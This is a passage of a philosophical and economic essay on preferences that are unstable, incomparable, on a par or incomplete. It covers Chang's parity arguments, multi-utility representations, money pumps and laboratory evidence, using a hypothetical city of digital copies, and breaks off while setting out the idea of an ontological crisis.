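Hoeffler and Ariely set out to learn which kinds of experience turn a shaky preference into a stable one. They thought that people construct their preferences when they first meet a type of product and rely more on settled ones as they get to know it. In the first experiment that Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, report, 84 students dealt with unpleasant noises that varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned, which largely determined the students' pay. The students began with 20 rounds of one of four kinds of practice:

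- Some only read descriptions of the noises.
- Some read the descriptions and heard the noises.
- Some chose between pairs in which one noise was clearly the better deal, and heard the one they chose.
- Some chose between pairs that forced them to trade one feature against another, and heard the one they chose.

All the students then made 45 choices among ten new noises, hearing the chosen one each time, and afterwards rated all ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student chose a noise that she later rated below the alternative. Among students who had practised by listening without choosing, this happened in 35% of the first nine choices and 21% of the last nine. The rate fell significantly in every group except the one that had practised on hard choices, apparently because those students' preferences had already stabilised. But the evidence that practising on hard choices helps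 is weaker than this suggests, because the total number of inconsistencies did not differ significantly between the groups that Hoeffler and Ariely had planned to compare.

Students who had practised on easy choices expressed the strongest preferences, but their choices were less consistent with their ratings than those of students who had practised on hard ones. Hoeffler and Ariely suspect that the easy choices made students overestimate how well they knew their own tastes. A survey that compares the example city with a miserable alternative might similarly make people confident in a preference they have never had to test.

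In a later experiment, 39 students each made 12 choices among sets of three microwave ovens and then rated the ovens. They chose faster as they went along and became more certain how much price, capacity and power mattered to them. In the first six choices, they picked an oven that they later rated below another in the same set 60% of the time, and in the last six they did so 49% of the time. Someone choosing at random would do so about two-thirds of the time, so the students improved, but their early choices were not much better than chance.

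None of this shows whether the students were discovering preferences or making them. Hoeffler and Ariely judged the choices against the final ratings, which the students gave only after making all their choices. Even if choosing had created the preferences, the early choices would have matched those ratings less well than the late ones.

### From later liking to earlier preference

When nearly everyone who tries a new gadget comes to prefer it to the old one, it is usually sound to infer that they had a latent preference for it all along. A man who wants to cook supper quickly tries a faster oven and likes it, but his aims are the same as before. In terms of Jeffrey's formula, his probabilities have changed and his utilities have not. People also tend to reach the same verdict whether they bought the oven, received it as a present or used a friend's. The simplest explanation is that they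 all already wanted a quick supper.

Beer is a harder case. Hoeffler and Ariely note that newcomers tend to like light, sweet beers, while more experienced drinkers tend to prefer bitter ones. They distinguish this from the process in their experiments, in which people became clearer about how much each feature mattered to them. A beer drinker who acquires the taste instead changes how much bitterness she considers ideal. It would be odd to say that she already preferred the bitter beer when she grimaced at her first sip, because being able to come to like something is different from preferring it.

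This goes much further in a world that changes its residents. Getting to know the example city would take years of living there, and by then a resident would have new friends, new ambitions and perhaps a new idea of who counts as herself. She would like the city partly because living there had changed her. A drug that made everyone glad to have taken it would also reliably make people like it, yet many would still firmly prefer not to take it.

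Inferring earlier preferences from later ones is also unreliable if people come to prefer whichever world they live in. Suppose everyone who moves to the city ends up preferring it to the present world, and everyone who stays ends up preferring the present world. If a later preference proved an earlier one, a woman deciding today would already prefer each world to the other. She can't hold both preferences, so the inference must be wrong in at least one direction, and the later preferences don't show which.

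Even people who all move to the city might come to feel differently about it depending on their first experiences there. Suppose a woman first gets to know copies as neighbours who look after her children. Ten years later, she might be fond of copying. If she had instead first met them at an election in which forty copies of one man outvoted her street, she might loathe it, although she would know the city equally well. If her attitudes before the move could have led to either result, they did not contain a defined preference about copying.

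Later liking is better evidence of an earlier preference when people reach it by different routes and for reasons they already accepted. Freedom from painful illness would probably meet both conditions, since people welcome it however they come by it. Nobody has comparable evidence about living among copies of oneself, and a trial would not easily supply it. A week in the city would teach a visitor little about life there, while twenty years would teach her a lot but might change the standards by which she judged it.

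## Four ways in which an evaluation can be missing

A woman who has read about the example city for a month may still be unable to say whether she prefers it to the present world. She may lack a fact, or the word "better" may be too vague to settle the case. Or neither world may be better than the other, without the two being equally good. Philosophers have mostly studied these possibilities as questions about which of two things is better, but the same distinctions apply to what a person prefers.

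### What "I can't say" may mean

One thing is better or worse than another only in some respect, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls a "covering consideration". Mozart may be more creative than Michelangelo, but he is not simply better. "All things considered" can also be a covering consideration, even if it only stands for a list of everything relevant. Some evaluations are missing only until someone names the respect. For example, the city is plainly better than the present world at preventing the diseases of old age.

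Once the respect is fixed, there are three familiar possibilities: the city is better, the present world is better, or the two are equally good. An evaluation can be missing in four ways:

- In a case of ignorance, one of the three claims is true, but the person doesn't know which.
- In a case of vagueness, none of the three is true, but they are not all false either, because the pair is a borderline case of "better".
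- In a case of incomparability, all three claims are false and the options do not compare in any other way.
- In a case of parity, all three claims are false, but the options are still comparable, through a fourth relation.

Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, traces the standard account of incomparability to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who required only that the three claims be false. The extra condition makes a difference only if parity exists.

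Indifference is not on the list because an indifferent person has ranked the two options as equal. For preferences in general, "better" in these definitions means "ranked higher by her existing attitudes", so ignorance can mean that she has not worked out what those attitudes imply. Even if she does not know how the city will turn out, she can still rank the options using Jeffrey's formula, as long as she has a probability and a utility for each outcome.

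### A slight improvement that settles nothing

A simple argument separates indifference from the other cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974, also in terms of preference. Raz later applied it to value, using a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Chang calls it the small-improvement argument, and it has three premises:

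1. *A* is neither better nor worse than *B*.
2. *A+*, a slightly improved version of *A*, is better than *A*.
3. *A+* is not better than *B*.

So *A* and *B* are not equally good. If they were, anything better than *A* would also be better than *B*. If two careers both scored exactly 50, a raise that took one of them to 51 would make it the better career. In Chang's example, neither a legal career nor a career in philosophy is better than the other, and adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary does not make the legal career better.

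Suppose the woman doesn't prefer the city to the present world, or the present world to the city. The planners then add a large park. She prefers the city with the park to the city without it, but still doesn't prefer it to the present world. If she is consistent, she was not indifferent between the original city and the present world.

How much more the argument excludes depends on how one reads its premises. If they mean only that she does not judge either world better, all four explanations remain. She could be ignorant of which world ranks higher, even after the park is added. If they mean it is false that either world is better, both before and after the city gets its park, they rule out ignorance and vagueness, leaving only incomparability and parity. But someone who suspects ignorance or vagueness will not grant the premises on that reading. *The small improvement argument* (2008)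 makes this objection on behalf of vagueness, and Chang has accepted that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

### Whether there is always an answer

On the epistemic view, one option is always better than, worse than, or exactly as good as another, and hard comparisons are hard because people cannot find out which. Its defenders can point out that very different things are difficult to compare, so it may be more sensible to be unsure which of two careers is better than to conclude that neither is. Others defend complete comparability by appealing to how comparative words work. They hold that for any comparative, such as "taller" or "better", one of two things must have the quality at least as much as the other.

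Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. Someone who has tasted both may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. She seems to know everything relevant, and she has authority over what tastes better to her. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that the taste of the first drink fades before she can compare it with the second, as he had found with whiskies. Chang therefore suggests using two dresses instead, since a person can see them side by side.

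For cases where nobody has this authority, Chang imagines a committee comparing two philosophers, Aye and Bea. After reading everything and arguing at length, its members conclude that neither has shown more talent. They take their research to be positive evidence for this conclusion, so they are not reporting a lack of evidence. If such judgements are common and always wrong, defenders of the epistemic view have to explain why people keep making the same mistake.

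Chang also gives a version of the small-improvement argument that does not depend on judging any particular pair. It compares two very different careers while the salary of one varies. That career is better than the other at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one. Chang assumes that a single dollar cannot turn it from worse to better, so at some salary in between it must be neither. If it were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn it from worse to better. At that salary, then, the career is not better than the other, worse than it, or equally good.

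The coffee example is persuasive about tastes but less helpful with the city, because a person can be wrong about where she stands on something unfamiliar, as Hoeffler and Ariely's students often were. The epistemic view also has a difficulty with preferences. There might be a fact about which career is better that no one can discover, but it is much harder to see what would make it true that a woman ranks the city above the present world if no choice or amount of reflection could ever reveal it.

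### From a bad sculptor back to Michelangelo

Chang uses a chaining argument to try to show that Mozart and Michelangelo can be comparable in creativity even if neither is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative.

Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Each is exactly like the one before but slightly worse in one respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang assumes that a slight change in one respect cannot turn two very different but comparable things into incomparable ones. Mozart is therefore comparable with the sculptor one step above Talentlessi, with the next one up, and eventually with Michelangelo. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they must stand in a fourth, which Chang calls being "on a par".

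She limits the argument to considerations that people can trade off against each other. Suppose two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one state of affairs and 9 and 10 in another, and nobody can weigh one person's well-being against the other's. One state then counts as better only if someone gains and nobody loses, so the two are incomparable. But raising the first person's well-being in the second state from 9 to 10 gives 10 and 10, which is better than the first state, so a slight change is enough to make the two comparable.

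A long series of small changes can also introduce something new. Raising a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600 in small steps may at some point put the lawyer in the upper class, which the original career did not offer. Chang answers that the argument needs only one chain where this does not happen. That may be enough to show that parity is possible, but it doesn't show that the city and the present world are on a par. If planners add copies of residents one by one, the copies may eventually be able to outvote everyone else, and a chain that includes that change varies more than one thing.

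The most direct objection compares the chaining argument to the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument depends on vagueness in "comparable" in much the same way. Perhaps the sculptors stop being comparable with Mozart somewhere along the chain, but at no exact point. Chang suspects that "comparable" is not vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable, but she grants that this may not be decisive. She relies mainly on a separate argument that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. Elson replies that her defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the chain.

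### Broome's collapsing argument

The philosopher John Broome offers the best-known argument that vagueness explains all these cases. It starts from a row of options. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles, 2007) illustrates this with candidates for a university job. Candidate B's teaching and research stay fixed, while a long row of A candidates is ordered by teaching quality, so the first are worse than B and the last are better. For some A candidates in the middle, neither they nor B seem better.

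Suppose that in this zone it is false that either candidate is better. The zone must end somewhere, and since "better" is vague, its upper edge should be blurred. Near that edge there should be an A candidate for whom it is false that B is better but indeterminate whether she is better than B. Under Broome's collapsing principle, if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. So this A candidate is definitely better than B, which contradicts the assumption that her case was indeterminate. The zone therefore cannot have blurred edges. Broome finds it more plausible that the whole zone is indeterminate and contains no incomparability.

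The principle has some appeal. If a prize must go to one of two people, and one is definitely not the better while the other may be, it seems obvious that the second should get it. But Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, derives a contradiction from the principle and the claim that there is a borderline case. He concludes that the principle is either false or, if there are no borderline cases, empty.

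An artificial ranking can produce this kind of contradiction. Suppose one man outranks another if he is bald and the other is not. Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, and Harry has a full head of hair. It is false that Harry outranks Herbert and indeterminate whether Herbert outranks Harry. The collapsing principle then implies that Herbert outranks Harry, so Herbert is definitely bald, which contradicts the assumption that he is a borderline case. A defender could restrict the principle to ordinary comparatives such as "better" and "redder", but would need a reason for the restriction.

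Chang objects to the row itself, because a small change to a career can introduce a new consideration or upset a balance, and then the careers don't run neatly from worse to better. Broome's later chapter, *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, offers two arguments for his view and describes neither as conclusive, but the vagueness view does not depend on the collapsing principle. It is also simpler. Evaluative words are vague anyway, so if vagueness also accounts for the hard cases, we don't need a fourth relation.

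### What a coin can settle

Chang rejects vagueness mainly because of how people may resolve a case. Suppose Jack has to put Herbert, a borderline case of baldness, in a pile marked "bald" or a pile marked "not bald", and nothing depends on the answer. Jack can decide by tossing a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they have no real disagreement. But if Jack puts Mozart in the "more creative than Michelangelo" pile and Jill does not, they still disagree, and either can argue the point. Chang concludes that the Mozart case is not a matter of how to use a word.

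Some defenders of vagueness reply that people dislike settling such questions arbitrarily because the stakes are high or because others might settle them differently. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, answers with the example of a teacher who has to judge which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the judgment, but arbitrarily declaring one the winner would still leave open which is more beautiful.

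The contrast may be less sharp than Chang suggests. Putting Herbert in the "bald" pile settles where he goes, but not whether he is bald in the ordinary sense. Chang also allows that there might be a kind of vagueness whose borderline cases stay open to argument, though she thinks its defenders would have to explain what it is. Her test therefore counts against vagueness as philosophers usually understand it, but doesn't rule out every form of indeterminacy.

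### Is the example city better than the present?

If the woman has no all-things-considered answer to this question, four kinds of evidence can help determine why. The table shows what to expect under each explanation, assuming she already prefers the slightly improved city to the original.

| Explanation | More information | Experts who know the facts | A slight improvement to the city | A coin toss over which world to call better |
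|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Leaves the tie in place | Agree that it is a tie | Settles the question | Acceptable, since neither is better |
| Ignorance | Settles it, if anyone can get the information | Agree, if they know enough | Usually leaves her unsure | Leaves the true answer unknown |
| Vagueness | Does not settle it | Hesitate | May not settle it | Acceptable as a choice of usage |
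| Incomparability | Does not settle it | Hesitate | May not settle it | Makes neither world better |
| Parity | Does not settle it | Hesitate | May not settle it | Leaves a real question open |

The easiest test is to give the woman more information. If she learns that the plan has a firm limit on copying and that copies raise their children together, and then wants the city without hesitation, that suggests she was ignorant, provided that what she learned did not change her values. If she is still torn after years of study, ordinary ignorance becomes less likely. But a believer in the epistemic view can always say that the decisive fact is one nobody can learn, and no experiment can refute that.

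Expert hesitation is weaker evidence here than it would be for a job appointment. There are experts on ageing, voting and computer systems, but nobody is an expert on living in the city, so the experts may hesitate because they are ignorant too. Firm disagreement among them would not count as hesitation.

The small improvement is informative mostly when it settles her choice, because she was then probably close to indifferent. If it doesn't, a researcher can increase the improvement until she prefers the city. The range of improvements over which she has no preference measures the size of the gap, but it does not identify which of the remaining explanations is right, since all of them allow for such a range.

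A fairer test than asking her to toss a coin between the two worlds would be to ask whether a coin toss could settle how a filing clerk labels the plan, with nothing else depending on the label. Almost anyone would refuse to gamble on where humanity lives. If she accepts the toss for the label, that points to vagueness, as long as the small improvement has already ruled out indifference. If she objects that the label would not answer the question, the explanation could be parity, but it could also be ignorance, since a coin toss cannot reveal a missing fact. Her discomfort alone proves little. Chang says that the open question is a feature of the comparison, not of how anyone feels about it.

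No simple test separates incomparability from parity. Under either, a sufficiently terrible version of the city can be worse than the present world, just as Talentlessi is less creative than Mozart. The best clue is probably whether she can weigh the considerations at all. She may be able to say how much longer life would have to be to make up for some loss of privacy, and become unsure only when the gain and the loss are fairly close. Chang's argument for parity depends on this kind of balancing.

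She may instead refuse to compare them. Raz describes people who are indignant when offered money to leave their spouse for a month. He thinks people can have that kind of companionship only if they refuse to compare it with money. A parent might feel the same about trading her child's uniqueness for extra years of life, which would suggest that the two are incomparable. But a person may also refuse because she ranks one far above the other, in which case she has a preference and no evaluation is missing.

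### What would fill each gap

Research can remove or at least reduce ignorance. Better forecasts of how copies will vote, or trials of a treatment for ageing, might give the woman the facts her ranking depends on. If the evaluation is missing because of vagueness, further study won't help, and people need to decide how to use their words. For example, the planners may claim that the city is better for "most residents" without saying whether forty copies of one man count as one resident or forty. Agreeing on a rule would settle what the phrase means, but not whether the lives of forty copies matter forty times as much as one life, which is a question about value. Vagueness is also a milder problem than having concepts that no longer fit the world at all, because a vague word still works in clear cases.

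Neither remedy works for incomparability or parity. A group could study the city for ten years and agree on every definition, and there would still be no ranking to discover. If a justified choice must be at least as good as the alternative, no one could justify choosing either world. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished this standard from a weaker one, which requires only that an option be no worse than the others. By the weaker standard, the woman could justifiably choose either world, though a series of such choices might leave her worse off. This problem can be stated precisely using the mathematics of incomplete rankings.

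Chang thinks that a choice needs some positive relation between the options, so she considers parity much less of a threat to rational choice than incomparability. When two options are on a par, a person may create a reason to choose one by committing herself to it. She may also drift into one, choosing it for the reasons that already supported it. If the woman commits herself to the city because she wants her children to grow up alongside people who do not age, she may come to have a definite preference for it. She would have created that preference rather than discovered it, but this need not involve any mistake or misleading question.

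Wlodek Rabinowicz has a different account, which defines parity in terms of preference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one thing is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two things are on a par if reason permits preferring either. People then need no fourth attitude besides preferring one, preferring the other and being indifferent. If the city and the present world are on a par in this sense, one neighbour may have a firm, defined preference for the city and another an equally firm one for the present world, without either being mistaken. Reason would require neither preference, but that would not show that either was missing.

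## Incomplete rankings and sets of utility functions

Most mathematical theories of choice rule out the woman's predicament by assuming *completeness*, the axiom that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed completeness in their 1940s expected utility theory, but conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed a parallel theory that drops this assumption. He thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real life, and he also found it hard to accept as a standard for how people ought to choose.

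### A set of functions in place of one

Expected utility theory concerns how people rank lotteries, which are options that yield prizes with known probabilities. Besides completeness and transitivity, it assumes independence and continuity. Independence requires that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity rules out abrupt jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly. If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, a single utility function represents them. She prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes.

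One function cannot capture a ranking with gaps, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so every pair of options comes out ranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of functions can do it. If a person meets all the conditions except completeness, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that, for any lotteries *p* and *q*:

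p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

Here E[u(p)] is the expected utility of *p* under the function *u*. She considers *p* at least as good as *q* exactly when every function in the set gives *p* at least as high a value as *q*. If some functions give *p* a higher value and others give *q* a higher value, she does not rank the two. The theorem requires the prizes to form a compact metric space, which any finite list of prizes does.

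Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, credit Aumann with the idea of describing incomplete preferences by many utility functions. In a 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann conceded that one of his theorems was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of functions define the ranking, or under a stronger version of one of his assumptions. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) interprets an incomplete ranking as the comparisons on which a family of complete rankings all agree.

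The woman who cannot rank the example city against the present world may see merit in two ways of valuing worlds, one that counts the welfare of digital minds and one that does not. Suppose they give these scores:

| World | Digital minds count | Digital minds do not count |
|---|---|---|
| Present world | 5 | 5 |
| Example plan | 9 | 3 |
| Improved plan, with a park | 9.5 | 3.5 |

The improved plan scores higher than the original in both columns, so she prefers it. Both plans score higher than the present world in the first column and lower in the second, so she ranks neither of them against it. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and here two conflicting evaluations cause it. She would consider the city at least as good as the present world only if an improvement added at least 2 points to both columns, and the present world at least as good as the city only if the city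 lost at least 4 points in both.

Each column has its own scale, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Adding a weighted average of the two columns to her set doesn't change her ranking, because an option that scores higher than another in both columns also scores higher in any weighted average of them. Dubra and colleagues' set of functions is unique only up to changes of this kind.

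The averages are still useful because each one is a way of filling the gaps in her ranking. If she gives the first column a weight of *w* and the second a weight of 1 − *w*, the example plan scores 3 + 6*w* and the improved plan 3.5 + 6*w*, while the present world stays at 5. Both plans rank above the present world when *w* is above 1/3, and both rank below it when *w* is below 1/4. Between those values, only the improved plan ranks above it. All three results are consistent with her existing preferences.

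Gaps in a ranking can also come from beliefs. In a theory by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has one utility function but a set of probabilities, and prefers an option only if it does better under all of them. The woman in the earlier example valued the peaceful version of the city at 10, the version in which one man's copies control every vote at −20, and the present world at 0. If she can say only that the chance of peace is between 0.5 and 0.8, the city's expected value could be anything from −5 to 4, so she cannot rank it against the present. Better forecasts might close this gap, but they would not tell her whether to count digital minds.

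### Trading down

Suppose the government has adopted the improved plan and the woman has the deciding vote on two later proposals. The first would abandon the plan and keep the present world. She does not prefer the improved plan to the present, so she votes yes. The second would replace the present world with the original plan, and again she has no objection and votes yes. Her two votes have replaced the improved plan with the original one, which is worse in both columns.

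Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, because each step is acceptable to the person but she ends up worse off by her own standards. A person with circular preferences wants to make every trade in the pump, whereas the woman merely has nothing against hers and could have voted no at either point without violating her preferences. Defenders of completeness, such as the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, answer that rational preferences should not even permit a sure loss.

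She went wrong by casting two votes that no single weighting of the columns supports. The second column supports her first vote, since 5 beats 3.5, and the first column supports her second vote, since 9 beats 5. But the first vote makes sense only if she gives the first column a weight of at most 1/4, and the second vote only if she gives it at least 1/3. If she keeps to one weight, nobody can pump her.

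She need not go that far. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that a person with incomplete preferences should refuse any option that she ranks below one she has already turned down. After giving up the improved plan, the woman would vote against the original one, but she could still move to worlds that she does not rank below the improved plan. Critics can object that past choices should not matter, since two people who face the same options with the same consequences have the same reasons. This objection assumes that her reasons depend only on what lies ahead, which someone who cares how her decisions fit together can reasonably reject. The rule protects her only if she remembers the first vote.

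Bewley suggested a different safeguard, keeping the status quo unless something else is better by every function in the set. The woman would then keep the improved plan. She would also have kept the present world if the government had never adopted the plan, so the rule protects her from the pump but makes the world she ends up in depend on where she starts.

All three safeguards make her later choices look as if they came from a more complete ranking than she had. An observer who saw only her vote against the original plan would conclude that she preferred the present world to it, but her earlier vote, or the rule she had adopted, determined how she voted.

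### Choosing among unranked options

Sen's weaker standard permits an option unless another is better, which leaves the woman free to choose either world. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which an option is permissible only if at least one acceptable way of weighing the considerations ranks it first. The two rules can give different answers when there are three options. Suppose there is a second city that runs on the unpaid labour of digital minds, and it scores 3 if they count and 9 if they do not. The woman ranks neither city against the present world, so Sen's standard permits the present. Levi's rule excludes it, because one of the two cities scores at least 6 whatever weight she gives the columns, and the present scores only 5.

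A third rule is to pick the option whose lowest score is highest, which here is the present world. This gives a definite answer, but it compares numbers across columns, so it needs a common scale that the set of functions does not provide.

Chance makes the problem harder. In "Take the Sugar" (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare imagined someone choosing between two closed boxes that contain prizes the person cannot rank. A coin toss has decided which prize is in which box, and one box also contains a dollar. In the woman's case, the prizes might be the present world and the example plan, and a park worth half a point in both columns might replace the dollar. If she takes the box with the park, her expected scores are 7.5 and 4.5. Otherwise, they are 7 and 4.

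She seems to have a simple reason to take the box with the park, since the odds are the same and the park is extra. But she knows that, however the coin landed, she will not prefer what she gets to what she gives up. Either she gets the improved plan instead of the present world, or she gets the present world with a park instead of the example plan, and she ranks neither pair. Hare concluded that she should take the box with the park. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield argued in 2014 that she need not, because she can be certain that the other box holds something no worse. Ralf Bader answered in 2018 that what matters is the overall chance of each prize, and by that test the box with the park is better.

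The set of functions agrees with Hare and Bader, but it has a stranger consequence. A coin toss between the example plan and the city of unpaid labour has an expected score of 6 in both columns, so the woman must prefer it to the present world, even though she prefers neither of its outcomes to the present. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, when preferences are incomplete, the independence axiom conflicts with the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The principle is attractive when the outcomes are whole worlds, since it would be odd for her to gamble the present world on two cities when she prefers neither to it.

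### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

Gaps in a person's ranking are hard to observe because someone who has to choose will choose something. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (2021) shows how little choices alone reveal. If 70% of a group pick the example city over the present world, the share who prefer it could be anything from zero to 70%, because everyone who picked it might have been unable to compare the two. Experimenters have therefore tried letting people decline to choose, and the main difficulty is showing that those who decline are not simply indifferent.

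Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let people pay a small cost to postpone choosing between a gamble and a sure sum. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, and the researchers concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, objected that this inference also requires assuming that incompleteness is linked to a wish to keep options open.

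Cettolin and Riedl instead asked people in Maastricht to choose between two urns 21 times. Drawing a ball of the chosen colour won €15. The first urn's mix of red and black balls was known and changed by five balls out of 100 each time, while the second's was unknown and stayed the same. Participants could also let a fair random device decide. Someone who is indifferent when the known chance is 40% should not be indifferent at 45%, so a person with complete preferences should use the device at most once. Of the 35 people in the analysis, 48% used it at least twice. The researchers dropped 20 others who made plainly bad choices, such as passing up a certain €15, but they report similar results with everyone included.

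They then replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment of €7.50, and 90% of people used the device at most once, which makes careless mistakes an unlikely explanation. In a third experiment, they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. If people's beliefs about that urn cover a range of probabilities, the gap should shift to higher odds on the known urn. It did, and about 60% of people used the device at least twice.

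People may also like leaving a decision to chance for its own sake. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between gambles, some easy to compare and some hard. One hard pair offered either an even chance of 50 cents or $4.50, or a safer gamble that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. When questions were repeated with others in between, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one. In a later part, 71% still varied their answers after the experimenters told them that each question would appear three times in a row. At least once in the experiment, 29% paid five cents to let a simulated coin decide.

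Indifference doesn't explain this well. If it did, people would vary their answers most when two gambles are worth nearly the same. But only 6% varied their answer to a question in which one gamble was worth just half a token (2.5 cents) more on average, because that gamble was plainly better. Between 39% and 51% varied their answer to each of the hard questions, although the average payments sometimes differed by more than seven tokens.

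Agranov and Ortoleva thought that most of the students were deliberately hedging. Their illustrative model also uses a set of utility functions. Each function gives a sure sum of money that would be as good as the gamble, and the gamble's value is the lowest of these sums. Mixing two gambles can raise that lowest sum, just as a coin toss between the two cities avoids the 3 that each scores in one column. Because every gamble gets a single value, the ranking is complete. People may therefore choose to randomise because their evaluations conflict, without having any gap in their final ranking.

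Cettolin and Riedl added an experiment to the published version of their study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), to test whether people randomised because their preferences were incomplete or because they had a taste for randomising. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, each explained some of the randomising.

### Asking people whether they know

Nielsen and Rigotti took a more direct approach, giving 639 people gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble might pay $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was, and another $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or answer that they did not know how they ranked them. Nielsen and Rigotti used the answers to estimate each person's tastes, and paid those chosen for a bonus according to what they would probably pick in a question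 they had never seen. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so people without a preference had a reason to say so.

At least once in 50 comparisons, 39% of people said they did not know. But they said so in only about 3% of all comparisons, and even those who used the answer did so in about 7%. Nielsen and Rigotti offer several reasons to think that people were not confusing this answer with indifference:

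- When both gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know.
- People used "don't know" for gambles that differed greatly and "exactly the same" for gambles that were close together.
- Of those who ever answered "don't know", 75% explained that they did not know which gamble they preferred.
- If a person could not rank a gamble against another, she should not have ranked a strictly better one below that other gamble. Roughly 80% of the relevant answers fitted this rule.

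Response times were less helpful. People took longest to answer "don't know" (10.5 seconds, compared with 8.8 for a clear preference), but the difference was not quite significant.

Most of the gaps seemed to come from tastes, not beliefs. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% said "don't know" at least once, as did 37% of new participants who learned the exact odds. This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's finding that repeated randomising almost vanished when the odds were known. However, using a random device twice within one orderly list is a stricter test than saying "don't know" once in 50 varied questions.

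When Nielsen and Rigotti made people choose, 4.0% of the choices broke transitivity, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences when people were free to abstain. People also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated. Some of these reversals are surely slips or passing moods, so the share of participants with incomplete preferences may be below the 98% implied by counting every reversal as a sign of incompleteness. Better evidence of incompleteness is that reversals were most common on the questions where other people had said they did not know, with a correlation of about 0.8.

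*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found a similar pattern with real goods. People who could put off choosing a headset, at a small cost, chose more consistently than people who had to pick one. For most of those who deferred, a model of transitive but incomplete preferences fitted their choices better than a model of ordinary rational choice.

Researchers disagree about how common these gaps are. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, attributes most mixing to random variation in choice and only a small share to incomplete preferences. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, find choices that even flexible models of complete preferences often cannot explain, and conclude that indifference, hedging and incompleteness all play a part. The safest reading is that many people have a few gaps, even among simple gambles.

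The share would presumably be larger for something like the example city. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payments and disguised others as arithmetic, 76% of a new group said "don't know" at least once. But those people lacked information or had trouble with the sums, and either problem could have kept them from saying which gamble they preferred even if their tastes were complete. The result shows that people will admit when they can't choose, but it is weaker evidence of how many would have no preference between two worlds they understood.

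### A number for every world

Almost everyone in these experiments could put some value on a dollar. The theory similarly assumes that its prizes can be valued. Dubra and colleagues start from a given collection of prizes, and every utility function in the set must assign a number to each. The woman's table therefore has an entry for the example city in both columns, but the two entries support opposite rankings. Someone who has no idea what a life among forty copies of herself would be worth has no number to enter, and adding more functions would not help because each would need a number too.

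She could try to express this by including a utility function for every value the city might have. But then she could not rank the city against anything, even a world in which everyone is tortured, which she is quite sure is worse. She would also lose her preference for the park, unless the functions tied the value of the improved plan to that of the original. She could restore both preferences by admitting only functions that rank the city above the tortured world and give some value to the park. She could do this because she already had views about torture and parks.

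If a person has no evaluation of the options, the model represents her ranking as incomplete, just as it would if she had two firm evaluations that conflict. But an argument about which evaluation deserves more weight can help only the person who is torn between two. A person who has none must first form one.

The model also takes the list of worlds as given. Suppose living in the city eventually produces a kind of relationship between copies that nobody could have imagined beforehand. The woman would have to add a row to her table or split an existing one, and neither of her functions contains a rule for filling in the new entries.

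## When the concepts behind a preference stop fitting the world

The woman's table only works if she can say what a digital mind is, how many a world contains and when one is well off. These concepts belong to her *ontology*, the set of objects and categories that a person or machine uses to describe the world. She formed it in a world where each mind has one body and keeps it for life.

An *ontological crisis* is the situation of an agent whose preferences rely on an ontology it has had to give up. There is a simple argument that such an agent has lost its preferences:

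1. An agent's preferences rank the states of its model of the world.
2. The agent replaces this model with a more accurate one, which has different states.
3. Neither the old preferences nor the new model determines a unique translation between the two sets of states.
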